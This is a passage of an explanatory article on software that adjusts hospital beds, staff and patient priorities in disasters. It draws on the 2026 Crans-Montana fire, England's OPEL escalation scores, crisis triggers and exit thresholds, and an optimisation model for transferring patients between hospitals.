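# Automated reconfiguration of hospital capacity and priorities in disasters: design and risks

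## What hospitals change in a disaster, and what software can change for them

In automated reconfiguration of hospital capacity, software proposes or carries out changes to how hospitals use their beds, staff and supplies during a disaster, and sometimes to which patients they treat first. The medical ideas come from disaster planning, which centers on surge capacity, the number of extra patients a hospital can care for by stretching its space, staff and supplies. Much of the software comes from the everyday work of finding beds for people stuck in emergency departments.

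### A fire in the Alps

In the early hours of 1 January 2026 a bar burned in Crans-Montana, a ski resort in the Swiss canton of Valais. The fire killed 41 people and put 116 in hospital, most of them with severe burns, according to FOPH's *Crans-Montana* (2026), the Swiss health office's page on the disaster. For a sense of scale, the Swiss alarm plan for burns, SII-SSC's *Personnes brûlées en Suisse* (2009), sets the threshold for a mass influx at five severely burned patients. The changes went roughly like this:

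- At 01:32 the alarm reached a local helicopter rescue service. Besides flying to the fire, it kept moving crews and refitting helicopters so that it could still answer other calls in the canton, as Air Zermatt's *Tragedy in Crans-Montana* (2026) recounts.
- During the night, flight coordinators at Rega, the national air-rescue service, asked hospitals in Switzerland and abroad how many beds they had free.
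- The regional hospital in Sion, which has no burn unit, filled up within hours. Leicester (2026), in *Swiss hospital director describes the rush to treat those injured*, reports that it opened all its operating rooms and that staff came in from holidays and nights out without waiting for a call.
- Shortly before 05:00 the health authorities of the neighbouring canton of Vaud asked Geneva's university hospitals to take patients from Valais. Five arrived, by helicopter or ambulance, according to HUG's *Incendie à Crans-Montana* (2026).
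- By 2 January the Valais hospital group had spread about 60 patients over its sites in Sion, Visp and Martigny, while Lausanne had 22 and Zurich's university hospital 13, by the count of Walder (2026), in *Switzerland in a state of emergency after the fire tragedy*.
- On 3 January Zurich's children's hospital was postponing planned operations, and other hospitals in the city had taken over patients and emergencies from the university hospital, as described in Swissinfo's *Swiss hospitals postpone surgeries to treat Crans-Montana fire victims*.

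Switzerland then ran short of specialist burn care and asked the European Union for help. Starting on 2 January, the EU's civil protection mechanism transferred 38 patients to clinics abroad, according to the official figure in GDK and BABS's *Brandkatastrophe Crans-Montana* (2026). All the patients who live in Switzerland had returned by mid-May.

Even simple patient counts are uncertain in the first days after a disaster. Leicester reports that about 80 seriously injured people reached Sion in three hours. Newsday (2026) reports the hospital director's figure of 55 gravely injured people who came by medical transport, plus others who came on their own. The two figures may count different groups of people.

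How the rescuers matched patients to beds matters most for automation. The director of the Valais rescue organisation described the procedure to Haigh (2026, *Special report*). Hospitals reported their free capacity to the canton's dispatch centre as it changed, and the centre's computers tracked vehicles, helicopters and individual rescuers live. The centre passed the capacity numbers to an officer at the scene, who decided which vehicle would take each patient and where.

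### Space, staff, supplies and systems

The most useful guide to what happens inside a hospital during a disaster, which news reports barely cover, is a pair of chapters from ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's information service for emergency planners. The first, *Surge Concepts*, divides surge capacity into space, staff, "stuff" (supplies) and systems. Systems are the arrangements, inside and outside the hospital, that coordinate the other three. They include load balancing, which means spreading patients across hospitals so that none is overwhelmed while others have room.

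Hospital staff follow standing orders for the first half hour to an hour. Once someone declares a mass-casualty incident, the emergency, surgical and intensive care departments call back their off-duty staff. If there was no warning, operating rooms hold all surgery that can wait. Pharmacists collect preset quantities of painkillers, sedatives and a few other drugs and take them to the emergency department. Supply and transport staff bring extra stock to the emergency department and the operating rooms. The guidebook says these things should happen "automatically", meaning that people do them without waiting for a further order.

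The next steps need more judgement. Ward staff identify patients who could go home or move to a lower level of care, and send them to a holding area to free their beds. Emergency staff reassess their current patients and move some to chairs or hallways. Staff put two patients in any room big enough for two. Nurses look after sicker patients than they usually do. A recovery room, where patients normally wake up after surgery, becomes a temporary intensive care unit.

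Some steps in a disaster response take longer than others. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills* describes an exercise at a Saudi hospital with actors as patients. The hospital activated the second level of its plan 17 minutes after the first notification and sent its critical capacity figures to the regional command centre three minutes later. But an hour after the hospital activated the plan, only five doctors and seven nurses from other departments had joined the emergency team, mainly because the text alerts went to hospital phones instead of personal ones. Automatic alerts also depend on having the right contact details. Because this was a drill, it provides no evidence about patient outcomes.

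Planners describe the strain on a hospital in three stages, which ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Care and Scarce Resource Decision-Making* defines by the quality of care that patients get:

- Conventional care is the usual quality of care, with existing beds, staff and supplies used to the full.
- Contingency care departs from usual practice but aims at an equivalent result. Intensive care in the recovery room is the standard example.
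- Crisis care means that resources have run short enough to put some or all patients at significantly greater risk of harm or death. Stable patients may lie in classrooms or lounges so that sicker ones can have the proper beds.

Crisis standards of care are the rules that a hospital or state prepares for the last stage, including how to allocate treatment when there isn't enough for everyone.

Events force hospitals into crisis conditions, and the task is then to get back out of them. Care can be at different stages for different patients in the same hospital. A shortage of a single drug with no substitute can create a crisis for the patients who need it while everyone else gets normal care, and software that gives the hospital one overall score can miss this. The stage is also hard to judge from outside. The Swiss reports make it clear that Sion was full and its intensive care under strain,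 but not whether any patient got worse care as a result.

### Who normally decides

If the usual beds and staff are enough, the nursing supervisor and the nurse in charge of the emergency department can handle the situation themselves. If not, the hospital sets up incident command, a temporary management structure with one incident commander at the top and sections for jobs such as planning. Incident command decides how far to expand care and which services to cut back, and it is responsible for knowing what is running short. American guidance calls its base the Hospital Command Center, which is different from the similarly named everyday bed-management units described below.

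Clinicians still make the decisions about individual patients, though ASPR TRACIE doesn't want them deciding alone. Early on, before anyone understands the situation, doctors may have to decide as best they can at the bedside, if possible with a second clinician. Later, incident command should have experts write common guidance so that patients in the same condition get the same decision on every ward. Decisions to withdraw treatment because of a shortage should involve the most people, including specialists in ethics and law. One purpose of sharing these decisions is to keep the clinician from bearing sole moral and legal responsibility for rationing.

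Outside the hospital, authority depends on the size of the event. In Switzerland, the canton leads at first and federal bodies take over when an incident becomes national, as Rega explains. For the burn patients who went abroad, the EU's emergency centre tracked available treatment places across Europe and allocated patients to them.

### Capacity and priority

According to ASPR TRACIE, a hospital facing a shortage can only move patients out, bring resources in, or allocate what it has. The first two options change capacity by moving people and things. Allocation changes priority by determining who goes first and, at worst, who goes without.

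A hospital can change its capacity greatly without lowering any patient's priority. After the attack of 7 October 2023, a hospital in southern Israel transferred 137 injured inpatients to other hospitals within 24 hours and another 44 within 48 hours. It also discharged ward patients who were well enough to leave, according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*.

The most familiar priority decision is triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need treatment and, when there are too many, by whether treatment is likely to save them. In *Crans-Montana fire* (Gilgen, Schlatter and Brandenberger, 2026), a member of the fire service describes how hard it was to leave someone on the ground as "too late".

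It is useful to distinguish decisions about capacity from decisions about priorities because mistakes in the second are harder to reverse. If a hospital opens a ward it turns out not to need, it has wasted staff time but can close the ward again. If it puts the wrong patient last, it may not be able to undo the harm. However, a single decision can affect both capacity and priorities. When the children's hospital in Zurich opened operating time for burned teenagers, it was managing capacity, but it also postponed other children's operations. Sending a patient to a hospital two hours away frees a bed but delays that patient's treatment. A program authorised only to "manage beds" can therefore end up setting priorities, even if none of its rules mention them.

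### Four degrees of automation

People call very different things "automated", but a working scale of four degrees is enough to sort them. Suppose intensive care is full, an emergency patient needs a bed there, and a patient in the unit looks well enough for an ordinary ward.

1. Display. The software shows that the unit is full and lists the patients' conditions. The staff work out what to do.
2. Recommend. The software proposes moving a particular patient to a particular bed. Nothing happens until a nurse or doctor accepts.
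3. Act unless a person objects. The software books the move and tells the staff, who have, say, ten minutes to cancel it.
4. Act alone. The software books the move and the staff find out from the new bed list.

A single product can automate different actions to different degrees. For example, it could page off-duty staff by itself, recommend bed moves, and only display who is waiting for a ventilator.

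The big step for software is from recommending changes to making them unless someone objects, because silence then counts as consent. This may be harmless on a quiet day, but in a disaster the person who should object is probably the busiest in the hospital and may not have time to.

Standing orders for the first hour of a disaster already run without further approval, but a person has to declare the incident first. Planners use "trigger" to mean a measured condition that starts or ends a set of emergency actions. If software both measured the condition and started the actions, they would begin without a person declaring the incident.

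### How far hospitals had gone by late 2026

Not very far, on the available accounts. Hospitals have plenty of software that displays and a growing amount that recommends.

*The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026), the broadest recent survey of the field, reviews "AI command centres", which are units inside one hospital or hospital group that manage beds and patient flow from live data. It reports that 68 of 6,093 US hospitals, about 1%, have a fully operational centre with AI, as do roughly 300 hospitals worldwide. These totals need some caution because the review also says that all 308 hospitals in Saudi Arabia have such centres, which is more than its world total. Varghese also acknowledges that the "AI" may be machine learning, simple predictive rules or older coordination technology. Simpler tools are far more common, with 71% of US hospitals using some kind of predictive AI, mostly for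 single jobs such as scheduling, imaging or billing.

In Varghese's examples, people act on what the software shows them. At Johns Hopkins, the staff who handle transfers, beds, transport and admissions use shared information to coordinate. At Bradford in England, staff use live data to anticipate bottlenecks and choose wards. Varghese also suggests that hospital leaders could set up protocols that automatically direct patients from poorly resourced hospitals to ones with room. This proposal would go beyond advising staff.

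Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital group, has one of the better-documented command centres. Gavin's *America doesn't have enough hospital beds. This could help* describes how the centre coordinates beds across the group's three Ann Arbor hospitals, using dashboards from its electronic records system and an AI tool, built by its own staff, for placing patients. After two years, adults at two of the hospitals spent 33% less time waiting for a bed. The group accepted 80% of requests to transfer patients in, up from 70%, and adult stays were 8% shorter after adjusting for how complicated the cases were. The managers estimated that the overall effect was equivalent to adding 63 adult beds. The centre cost $2.1 million to build and $1.5 million a year to staff.

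Those are large gains, but they come from a before-and-after comparison, and the hospitals changed many other things at the same time, including how they handle discharges and rank transfer requests, so we can't tell from these figures how much the placement tool contributed. Gavin also doesn't explain how the tool chooses beds. Staff appear to make the final decisions. They use the screens when deciding whom to move or accept, and the manager of the patient-flow team says her people feel "better supported to make difficult decisions". The tool therefore most likely counts as "recommend". In this account, the closest it has come to a mass movement of patients is the planned transfer of 186 inpatients into a new building.

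Hospitals can also buy forecasts. On 15 September 2026 GE HealthCare launched a product that predicts capacity shortages up to 72 hours ahead, Pennic (2026) reports in *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations to Deliver 72-Hour Predictive Inpatient Capacity*. One model projects the pressure on each unit from expected patient numbers, staffing and incoming requests. Another estimates the day each patient will go home, and recalculates it every hour. The system then sends ranked recommendations to charge nurses (who run a ward's shift) and unit managers, so it too only advises. Duke Health and The Queen's Health Systems are to be the first users. The launch does not show that the forecasts are accurate. The three-day forecast would be of little help in a sudden disaster such as a bar fire, which hospital records cannot predict. The discharge estimates might be more useful, because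 a hospital that has to clear beds at two in the morning needs to know who can leave.

A coordination centre is a state or regional office that gathers bed data and places patients across independent hospitals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *State coordination centers boost load balancing in healthcare*, 19 of 44 US state hospital associations (43.2%) surveyed around the end of the Covid-19 pandemic reported having one. Only two of the twelve centres that answered in detail could compel a hospital to accept a patient.

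None of these accounts, from the Valais dispatch centre to the newest forecasting product, describes software that changes the rules of care by itself in an emergency, such as by declaring crisis standards, cancelling a day's surgery or reordering the patients waiting for treatment. Such software may still exist, since a bed-assignment rule in a hospital's everyday software could shift priorities under strain without anyone writing about it.

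## Measuring strain and deciding when crisis rules start and end

Software needs a measure of how full the hospital is before it can recommend opening a ward or starting crisis rules. Fullness is hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as a bed.

### What counts as a bed

A hospital's licensed beds are the most it may legally run, while its staffed beds are those with enough nurses and doctors to care for a patient today. The licensed count rarely changes, so it is easy to report, but it is of little use in an emergency. The staffed count can fall when nurses are ill or rise when off-duty nurses come in. A hospital with 400 licensed beds, 340 staffed beds and 330 patients has 70 free beds by the licensed count, but only 10 by the staffed count.

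The number of staffed beds is partly a matter of judgement. In *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*, a study of Swedish hospitals, the method of counting varied between departments, but generally the chief physician estimated how many patients the staff on each ward could reasonably care for. Two chief physicians with identical wards could therefore report different occupancy without either being clearly wrong. Patients can also outnumber staffed beds, so the study included an occupancy band for "above 115%".

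Strain also differs by type of bed. *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England* measures occupancy during the first wave of Covid-19 against the expanded number of beds that hospitals had opened. Out of 11,851 hospital-days (one hospital for one day), every general bed was full on only 10, while every ventilator bed was full on 226. A single occupancy figure for the whole hospital would have hidden most of the shortage of ventilator beds.

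### How the numbers arrive

Most automatic bed counts start with messages from the hospital's patient record system. When a clerk or nurse admits, moves or discharges someone, the system sends a short message in a format from HL7, the body that writes the main data standards for health care. The receiving software adds a patient to the ward's total or takes one away. The count doesn't change until staff record what happened. If a ward sends six patients home at noon and the nurse records it at three, the count is six too high for three hours.

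These messages also track patients, not beds or staff, so the hospital has to check other systems or ask whether an empty bed is clean and has a nurse available.

Reporting to outside bodies adds more delay. A federal rule that took effect on 1 November 2024 required US hospitals to report their bed capacity and occupied beds once a week, along with cases of Covid-19, flu and RSV (a common lung virus). Weekly reports are adequate for following a flu season but far too slow for a fire. HL7 has published a design for faster reporting called SANER (Situational Awareness for Novel Epidemic Response), which uses FHIR, HL7's newer standard for exchanging health data over the web. A health authority publishes the definition of a measure, such as occupied intensive care beds, and each hospital's software calculates it from the hospital's records and returns it in a standard report. This saves a lot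 of retyping, but someone still has to decide how many patients a ward's nurses can safely look after.

Hospitals also have reasons to overstate or understate their strain. A hospital that reports free beds may receive other hospitals' patients. One that reports severe strain may get help, but it also gets phone calls from its superiors. It is hard to say how often this changes what hospitals report. *Demonstration of a Fair Level of Agreement Between Escalation Scores* compared the strain scores that hospital managers reported with an analysis of their hospitals' own data and found only "fair" agreement. This could mean that managers were gaming the scores, or that they knew things the data didn't capture. Either way, a program that uses the reported score will sometimes act differently from one that uses the raw data.

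### OPEL, step by step

England has an unusually explicit system for acting on data like these. NHS England, the body that leads the English health service, introduced the Operational Pressures Escalation Levels (OPEL) in 2016 to standardise how hospitals respond to strain. The newest edition appears to be the *Integrated operational pressures escalation levels (OPEL) framework 2024 to 2026*, which NHS England published on 2 December 2024 and updated on 23 May 2025.

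Every hospital with a major emergency department scores itself on ten measures, each worth 0 to 3 points. The cut-offs below come from NHS England's *Appendix B*. The last column shows an invented hospital.

| Measure | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ambulance handover since midnight (minutes) | under 15 | 15–30 | over 30–60 | over 60 | 25 → 1 |
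| Emergency patients dealt with inside 4 hours | over 95% | over 78–95% | over 60–78% | 60% or less | 74% → 2 |
| Occupancy of emergency areas for serious cases | 80% or less | over 80–90% | over 90–100% | over 100% | 88% → 1 |
| Median time to treatment since midnight (minutes) | 60 or less | over 60–120 | over 120–240 | over 240 | 75 → 1 |
| Emergency patients there over 12 hours | 2% or less | over 2–5% | over 5–10% | over 10% | 4% → 1 |
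| Emergency patients waiting for a specialist team, as a share of general beds | 2% or less | over 2–5% | over 5–8% | over 8% | 3% → 1 |
| Bed occupancy | 85% or less | over 85–92% | over 92–98% | over 98% | 92% → 1 |
| Beds holding patients who no longer need to be in hospital | 10% or less | over 10–15% | over 15–20% | over 20% | 18% → 2 |
| Patients discharged the previous day, as a share of beds | over 30% | over 20–30% | over 10–20% | 10% or less | 18% → 2 |
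| Beds closed to control infection | 0.5% or less | over 0.5–2.5% | over 2.5–5% | over 5% | 0.4% → 0 |

The example comes to 12 points. The points are then "normalised" to a score out of 100, which lets NHS England compare services with different numbers of measures. A score up to 15 is level 1, above 15 and up to 40 is level 2, above 40 and up to 70 is level 3, and anything higher is level 4.

The framework's Appendix A sets the conversion formula. The most natural reading is that the score is the share of the maximum points:

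score = 100 × points ÷ 30

NHS England's *Appendix E* (2024) fits this reading, since it applies the same four bands to the NHS 111 telephone service, which has only six measures and can score at most 18 points. If the reading is right, a hospital is at level 1 with 0 to 4 points, level 2 with 5 to 12, level 3 with 13 to 21 and level 4 with 22 or more.

The example hospital's 12 points give a score of exactly 40, the top of level 2. Suppose it has 500 beds and 460 patients, or 92% occupancy. One more admission raises occupancy to 92.2%, which increases the bed measure from 1 point to 2, the total to 13 and the score to 43.3, moving the hospital to level 3. If the staff then open two extra beds, occupancy falls to 91.8% and the hospital returns to level 2, even if no additional nurse has come on duty.

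Any system with cut-offs has cases like this. A bigger problem is that adding up points lets good results cancel bad ones. A hospital could have the worst possible score on four of the ten measures, with, say, over 98% of its beds full and more than a tenth of emergency patients kept in the emergency department for over 12 hours, and still be rated level 2 if the other six scores were perfect. The bands also hide large changes, because occupancy of 92.1% and occupancy of 98% both earn 2 points.

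None of OPEL's ten measures counts staff, ventilators or intensive care beds. English hospitals track intensive care on a separate scale, CritCon. OPEL mainly measures how well patients are moving from the ambulance to the emergency department, to a ward and then home. That is useful in winter, but a burn disaster could occupy all of a hospital's burn nurses while most of these measures still looked normal.

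Some of the measures also react slowly. The discharge figure covers the previous day, so it doesn't reflect today's events. Hospitals report ambulance handover and time to treatment only for everyone since midnight, so a sudden deterioration in the evening may barely change them. The telephone service, by contrast, reports its average answering time both for the last hour and since midnight. Suppose it has answered 2,000 calls by 8 p.m. in an average of 2 minutes, and then answers 200 calls in the next hour in an average of 20 minutes. The hourly figure of 20 minutes scores 3 points, while the figure since midnight is 3.6 minutes and scores 1 point.

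A region's score is the average of its hospitals' scores, weighted by their number of emergency visits. If three hospitals have 60%, 30% and 10% of the visits and score 30, 30 and 95, the region scores 36.5, which is level 2, even though the smallest hospital is overwhelmed. When any hospital is at level 3 or 4, NHS England sensibly expects the regional bodies above it to carry out their own actions for that level, whatever the average.

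The main problem with using OPEL in disasters may be that hospitals already score high on it. *Response to winter pressures in acute services* surveyed hospital units on one winter day, under an older version of the scale. Of the 85 units with a known level, 43 were at level 3 and 12 at level 4. Patients had waited in emergency department corridors at more than half the units. If two-thirds of hospitals are at the top two levels on a winter weekday, their scores have little room to rise after a disaster such as a train crash.

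### When a feed fails

When a measure doesn't arrive, NHS England tells the hospital to resubmit the last known value. It forbids blank returns because they would make the hospital look less strained than it is. NHS England's *Appendix K* (2024) requires staff to escalate any late or missing submission by 10:30 each morning, with a reason, a time for fixing it and the name of the person responsible.

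Suppose the example hospital's bed feed fails overnight when occupancy is 92%, and by morning occupancy has reached 99%. The correct total would be 14 points, a score of 46.7, which is level 3. Under the rule, the hospital resubmits 92%, scores 40 and stays at level 2. This is closer than the 36.7 it would have scored if the blank had counted as zero. But an old value is always too low when strain is rising, and too high when strain is falling, which can keep emergency measures going for longer than necessary.

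The error can also delay its own discovery. Hospitals have to score themselves at least once a day, by 10:00. NHS England's *Appendix F* (2024), the list of actions for acute hospitals, raises this to every four hours at level 3 and every two hours at level 4. So if a stale number keeps a hospital at level 2, nobody has to score it again until the next morning.

Software could handle this better by calculating the score twice, with the missing measure at its best and at its worst. The example hospital has 11 points without the bed measure, so its total must be between 11 and 14, and its level is 2 or 3. If the software showed "level 2 or 3, bed data seven hours old" instead of "level 2", the manager would know to phone the wards.

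The worst option is to treat a missing value as a healthy one. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) rates how badly six organ systems are failing, from 0 to 24. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, followed other researchers in scoring missing parts as 0, meaning normal. Of the patients placed in the top priority group when they first needed a ventilator, 30.7% lacked three or more of the six parts, and only 20% of those patients survived, about the same as in the lowest priority group. They were given top priority partly because their missing values had been scored as normal.

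Data can also be missing for a whole hospital system. The study of English beds in 2020 had no data from any hospital for 29 March and 24 May, both Sundays, and Covid-19 admissions were climbing on the first of those dates.

### Whether a number can declare a crisis

Each OPEL level triggers a list of actions that NHS England expects hospitals at that level to carry out. This score, too, can change who gets treated first. At level 4, a hospital suspends non-essential services such as routine blood tests, and reschedules some planned surgery and cancer treatment under the direction of its chief operating officer or someone more senior.

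Still, people decide how to respond to the score. Managers may leave out an action if they report doing so, and they may start the actions for a higher level early if they can justify it. Declaring an incident, the formal step that activates England's emergency plans, is a separate decision. According to NHS England, a hospital can be at level 1 and have declared an incident, and one that has been stuck at level 4 need not declare one. In NHS England's *Appendix J* (2024), which covers the regional bodies, level 4 prompts people to consider using the emergency framework. The telephone service's worst score likewise permits a request for national help, but an on-call team decides each case.

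People therefore make the final decision, an arrangement that the National Academies' *Toolkit Part 2*, American guidance for hospitals writing their own disaster triggers, defends. A single ward can have a firm rule, such as what to do in a fire. But the National Academies argue that many triggers for a whole hospital need "at least a degree of interpretation", because they raise questions without yes-or-no answers, such as how much of the hospital to evacuate and where to send psychiatric patients. Activating the full plan is also expensive, and the first reports of a disaster are often unclear.

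The toolkit's own examples partly contradict this. One of its triggers for crisis care is the loss of electrical power or the failure of a generator, which requires no interpretation. One of its triggers for contingency care, "Inpatient census exceeds conventional beds", is a comparison of two numbers. Software could detect both immediately, but it couldn't easily choose the response. After a power failure, the hospital is to evacuate or divert patients "if possible", consider sheltering in place, and put people who depend on ventilators on hand-operated bags or battery-powered machines. Interpretation seems to be needed mostly in choosing what to do. This suggests letting software raise the alarm by itself and call the decision-makers together, which would save time when people are slow to declare a crisis.

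The argument for interpretation is much stronger for rationing, and New York in 2020 is the best test of it. Walsh and colleagues studied a hospital group that owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic. In their simulation, they assumed that a crisis begins when demand passes 95% of that supply, or 250 patients. The group passed that threshold on 31 March. In the simulation, the state's rationing rules then applied for about 15 days.

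Every patient in the study actually got a ventilator. The count of 263 left out anaesthesia machines, which can also keep a patient breathing and which the National Academies list among the options to try before any triage. An automatic rule at 95% would have started rationing in a hospital group that managed to avoid it. Walsh and colleagues chose the threshold to test the rationing rules, and nobody proposed automating it, but it looks reasonable enough that a committee might well adopt it.

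According to the National Academies, crossing a crisis threshold should start a process in which experts meet, staff look for substitutes and someone asks neighbouring hospitals for supplies. They treat taking a treatment away from anyone as the last resort. Software could reasonably start this process, but a person needs to confirm that the substitutes have run out before any patient loses a treatment.

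### How much warning a threshold gives

A threshold on current strain is easy to check and hard to dispute, but reaching it may leave little time to respond. Walsh and colleagues report how much of the ventilator supply was in use before the threshold was crossed. The middle column converts their percentages to numbers of patients.

| Days before the crisis line | Ventilators in use (of 263) | Share of supply |
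|---|---|---|
| 14 | about 74 | 28.0% |
| 7 | about 160 | 60.8% |
| 5 | about 204 | 77.6% |
| 0 | 250 | 95% |

Two weeks before the line was reached, almost three-quarters of the ventilators were idle, so a manager looking only at that number had no reason to worry. An alarm set at 75% of ventilators in use would have gone off five to seven days before the line. An alarm at 90% would have given about a day and a half of warning, if the last stretch of the rise was steady. That is enough time to call in staff and postpone operations, but probably not enough to buy ventilators in a city where every other hospital wants them too.

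The alternative is to act on a forecast, and the same figures can be used to test a simple one. A week before the group reached the 250-patient line, it had added about 86 patients in seven days. If it kept adding patients at that rate, it would reach 250 in a little over seven days, which is almost exactly right. Assuming compound growth, as is natural in an epidemic, would have put the crossing three days too early, because the count had slightly more than doubled in a week and at that pace would have reached 250 in four days.

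The straight-line forecast was less accurate with more recent data. Between seven and five days before the crisis, the group added about 22 patients a day. At that pace, the crisis would have come in two days, but it was five days away. Any of these forecasts would have been a useful prompt to start looking for ventilators, but none was accurate enough to justify withholding a ventilator on the predicted day.

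The harm from a false alarm differs in the same way. If a hospital calls in twenty nurses because of a wrong forecast, it pays for some unnecessary shifts. Forecasts are a good basis for actions like this, which a hospital can undo. For rationing, the National Academies list projections that exceed a hospital's surge capacity as an example of a crisis trigger, but immediately add that triggers should be based on the depletion of available resources. This seems right, because a hospital still has time to prevent a shortage that hasn't happened yet.

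A sudden disaster may come without warning. On the night of the Crans-Montana fire, a daily score due at 10:00 would have come after staff had made most of the important decisions. In that situation a hospital needs the other kind of trigger in the toolkit, which opens the command centre when staff expect more than a set number of seriously injured patients. This trigger requires someone to phone in an estimate of how many to expect.

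### Why forecasts fail when they matter most

Forecasting software learns from past patients, and in a disaster the patients are different. Its forecasts can be far off even if it predicts the number of arrivals correctly. In a steady state, the number of beds a unit needs is the number of new patients per day multiplied by their average stay in days. A unit with 20 new patients a day who each need a ventilator for 5 days needs 100 ventilators, but it needs 240 if each patient needs one for 12 days. A program that had learned the shorter stay would predict fewer than half the ventilators required, and it would look accurate for the first few days, until patients stayed past their expected discharge.

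The twelve-day figure is the median time on a ventilator among the New York crisis patients, a quarter of whom needed 25 days or more. Burn care can take far longer, as the return of the last Crans-Montana patients in May suggests.

The mix of diseases changes too. In New York, 84.7% of the crisis patients tested positive for Covid-19, whereas some planners had assumed that a surge big enough to need rationing would involve many conditions at once. Software errors tend to cancel out across a mixed group of patients, but they are all in the same direction when nearly everyone has the same new disease.

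The best-known real failure involved a commercial program that many US hospitals use to monitor patients' records and warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that daily alerts rose as Covid-19 arrived, even though the hospitals were treating fewer patients. The increase meant more interruptions for each nurse at a bad time, though it doesn't prove that the program was wrong, since the remaining patients were sicker and Covid-19 can itself cause sepsis. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because so many were spurious, as Finlayson and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

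That program issued warnings about individual patients and didn't forecast beds, so this is indirect evidence about capacity software, but the same mechanism applies. A hospital's own response can also make capacity forecasts wrong. Once managers cancel planned surgery, the usual Monday admissions disappear, but a program trained on the normal pattern will still predict them.

One practical defence is to keep checking the forecast against what happened. If yesterday's forecast for today was off by 40 beds when its normal error is 10, the software should show a warning and stop triggering anything until a person has reviewed the forecast. The hospital can then use current counts, which at least don't depend on past data.

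### Ending crisis rules

Planners write much more about starting emergency measures than about stopping them. But measures stopped too early have to be restarted, and keeping measures in place too long leaves patients in worse conditions than necessary.

The simplest design uses the same threshold to start and end crisis rules, but the rules can then switch on and off repeatedly when demand hovers around it. The usual remedy is to set the exit threshold lower than the entry threshold. OPEL has only one set of bands, but managers can achieve a similar effect by continuing a level's actions after the score drops, so that the actions have time to work.

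This example compares the two designs for a hospital group with 263 ventilators, using invented daily counts. The first starts crisis rules at 250 ventilator patients (95% of capacity) and ends them when the count falls below 250. The second also starts them at 250 but ends them only after two days in a row at 223 or fewer (85%).

| Day | Patients | One threshold | Separate exit |
|---|---|---|---|
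| 1 | 244 | off | off |
| 2 | 251 | on | on |
| 3 | 248 | off | on |
| 4 | 252 | on | on |
| 5 | 247 | off | on |
| 6 | 253 | on | on |
| 7 | 240 | off | on |
| 8 | 229 | off | on |
| 9 | 222 | off | on |
| 10 | 219 | off | off |

With one threshold, the rules change six times in ten days, and staff would soon lose track of which ones applied. A separate exit threshold reduces this to two changes but keeps crisis rules in force for eight days instead of three. That is acceptable if the rules only keep an extra ward open. If they let doctors refuse someone a ventilator, patients could die because of the five extra days.

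Hospitals should keep crisis arrangements in place but ration only on days when there is an actual shortage. This matters because demand can be uneven, as it was in New York. In the simulation by Walsh and colleagues, up to 29 patients went without a ventilator on the worst day and there were later peaks of 16, but on two days in the middle of the crisis the average was less than one. A triage committee that stays in place through such a lull can start again quickly, and in the meantime doctors should use any free ventilator without applying the rationing rules.

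Time limits also help. Under OPEL, they require more senior people to look at the problem, although nothing ends automatically when the time is up. When a hospital or region has been at level 4 for more than 24 hours, the problem goes to NHS England's regional office, and after more than 48 hours it goes to the national team. Regional bodies must also set targets for getting back to level 3 within 24 hours.

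An expiry date is stronger because the rules lapse unless a named person renews them. In the example, rules with a 72-hour limit that started on day 2 would come up for renewal on day 5. With 247 patients, someone would surely renew them. On day 8, with 229 patients and falling, a committee might let them lapse, two days before the automatic exit. If a busy manager does nothing, the emergency measure ends instead of continuing. The rules could therefore lapse in the middle of the worst night, so the software should warn people repeatedly, starting several hours ahead.

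Hospitals return to normal care gradually. The National Academies suggest shortening shifts, moving the ratio of staff to patients back towards its usual level and releasing the least qualified temporary staff first. Their example triggers for this stage are observable events, such as the return of electrical power or a medical ward reaching a set number of patients per nurse. They deliberately name no trigger based on predictive data. A forecast of improvement may justify planning the return, but the hospital waits until the beds and nurses are available, and it continues its extra monitoring until the incident has clearly ended.

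## Sending patients to hospitals with room

A hospital can run out of beds while another nearby has plenty. In the winter of 2021–22, a group of five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, DC, had its largest wave of Covid-19. At the peak, one hospital had nearly twice as many Covid-19 patients in intensive care as beds set aside for them, while another never filled more than three-quarters of its own. The group as a whole peaked at 97% of the beds set aside for these patients, so in principle it had just enough room for everyone (Parker, Ganjkhanloo and colleagues, 2024, *Optimal Hospital Capacity Management During Demand Surges*).

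This unevenness is dangerous. *Statewide Transfer Coordination and Patient Transfer Rates Among Hospitals During Occupancy Stress* (Richert, Diao and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that strain on hospitals accounted for one in four Covid-19 deaths in the United States. It also notes that transfers between hospitals fell during surges, when patients needed them most, because requests failed for lack of beds and staff.

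Load balancing can happen before patients arrive, by sending ambulances to a different hospital, or afterwards, by moving them out of a crowded emergency department. The calculation is much the same in both cases.

### The calculation

The most useful version to start with comes from Parker, Sawczuk and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Resource and Demand Redistribution for Healthcare Systems Under Stress from COVID-19*. A planner supplies a forecast of new patients for each hospital and day, the number of staffed beds, and the usual length of stay. The software then chooses how many new patients each hospital should send to each of the others, so as to make this total as small as possible:

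total = Σ o(i,t) + c × Σ s(i,j,t)

Here o(i,t) is the number of patients above capacity at hospital i on day t, s(i,j,t) is the number sent from hospital i to hospital j that day, c is the penalty for each transfer, and Σ means adding up over all hospitals and days. If c is 0.1, ten transfers count as much as one patient spending one day above capacity. The penalty is optional, but many plans can remove the same overflow, and even a small penalty makes the software pick one with few transfers.

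The plan has to stay within some limits:

- Beds: o(i,t) is at least n(i,t) − b(i), the number of patients minus the number of beds, and never less than zero. An empty bed in one hospital therefore doesn't cancel out a patient without a bed in another.
- Arrivals: a hospital can send away only patients who arrived that day. If p(i,t) is the number of arrivals, the transfers out of hospital i on day t can't add up to more than p(i,t).
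- Transport: planners can cap the number of transfers, rule out pairs of hospitals that are too far apart, and add a penalty for distance.
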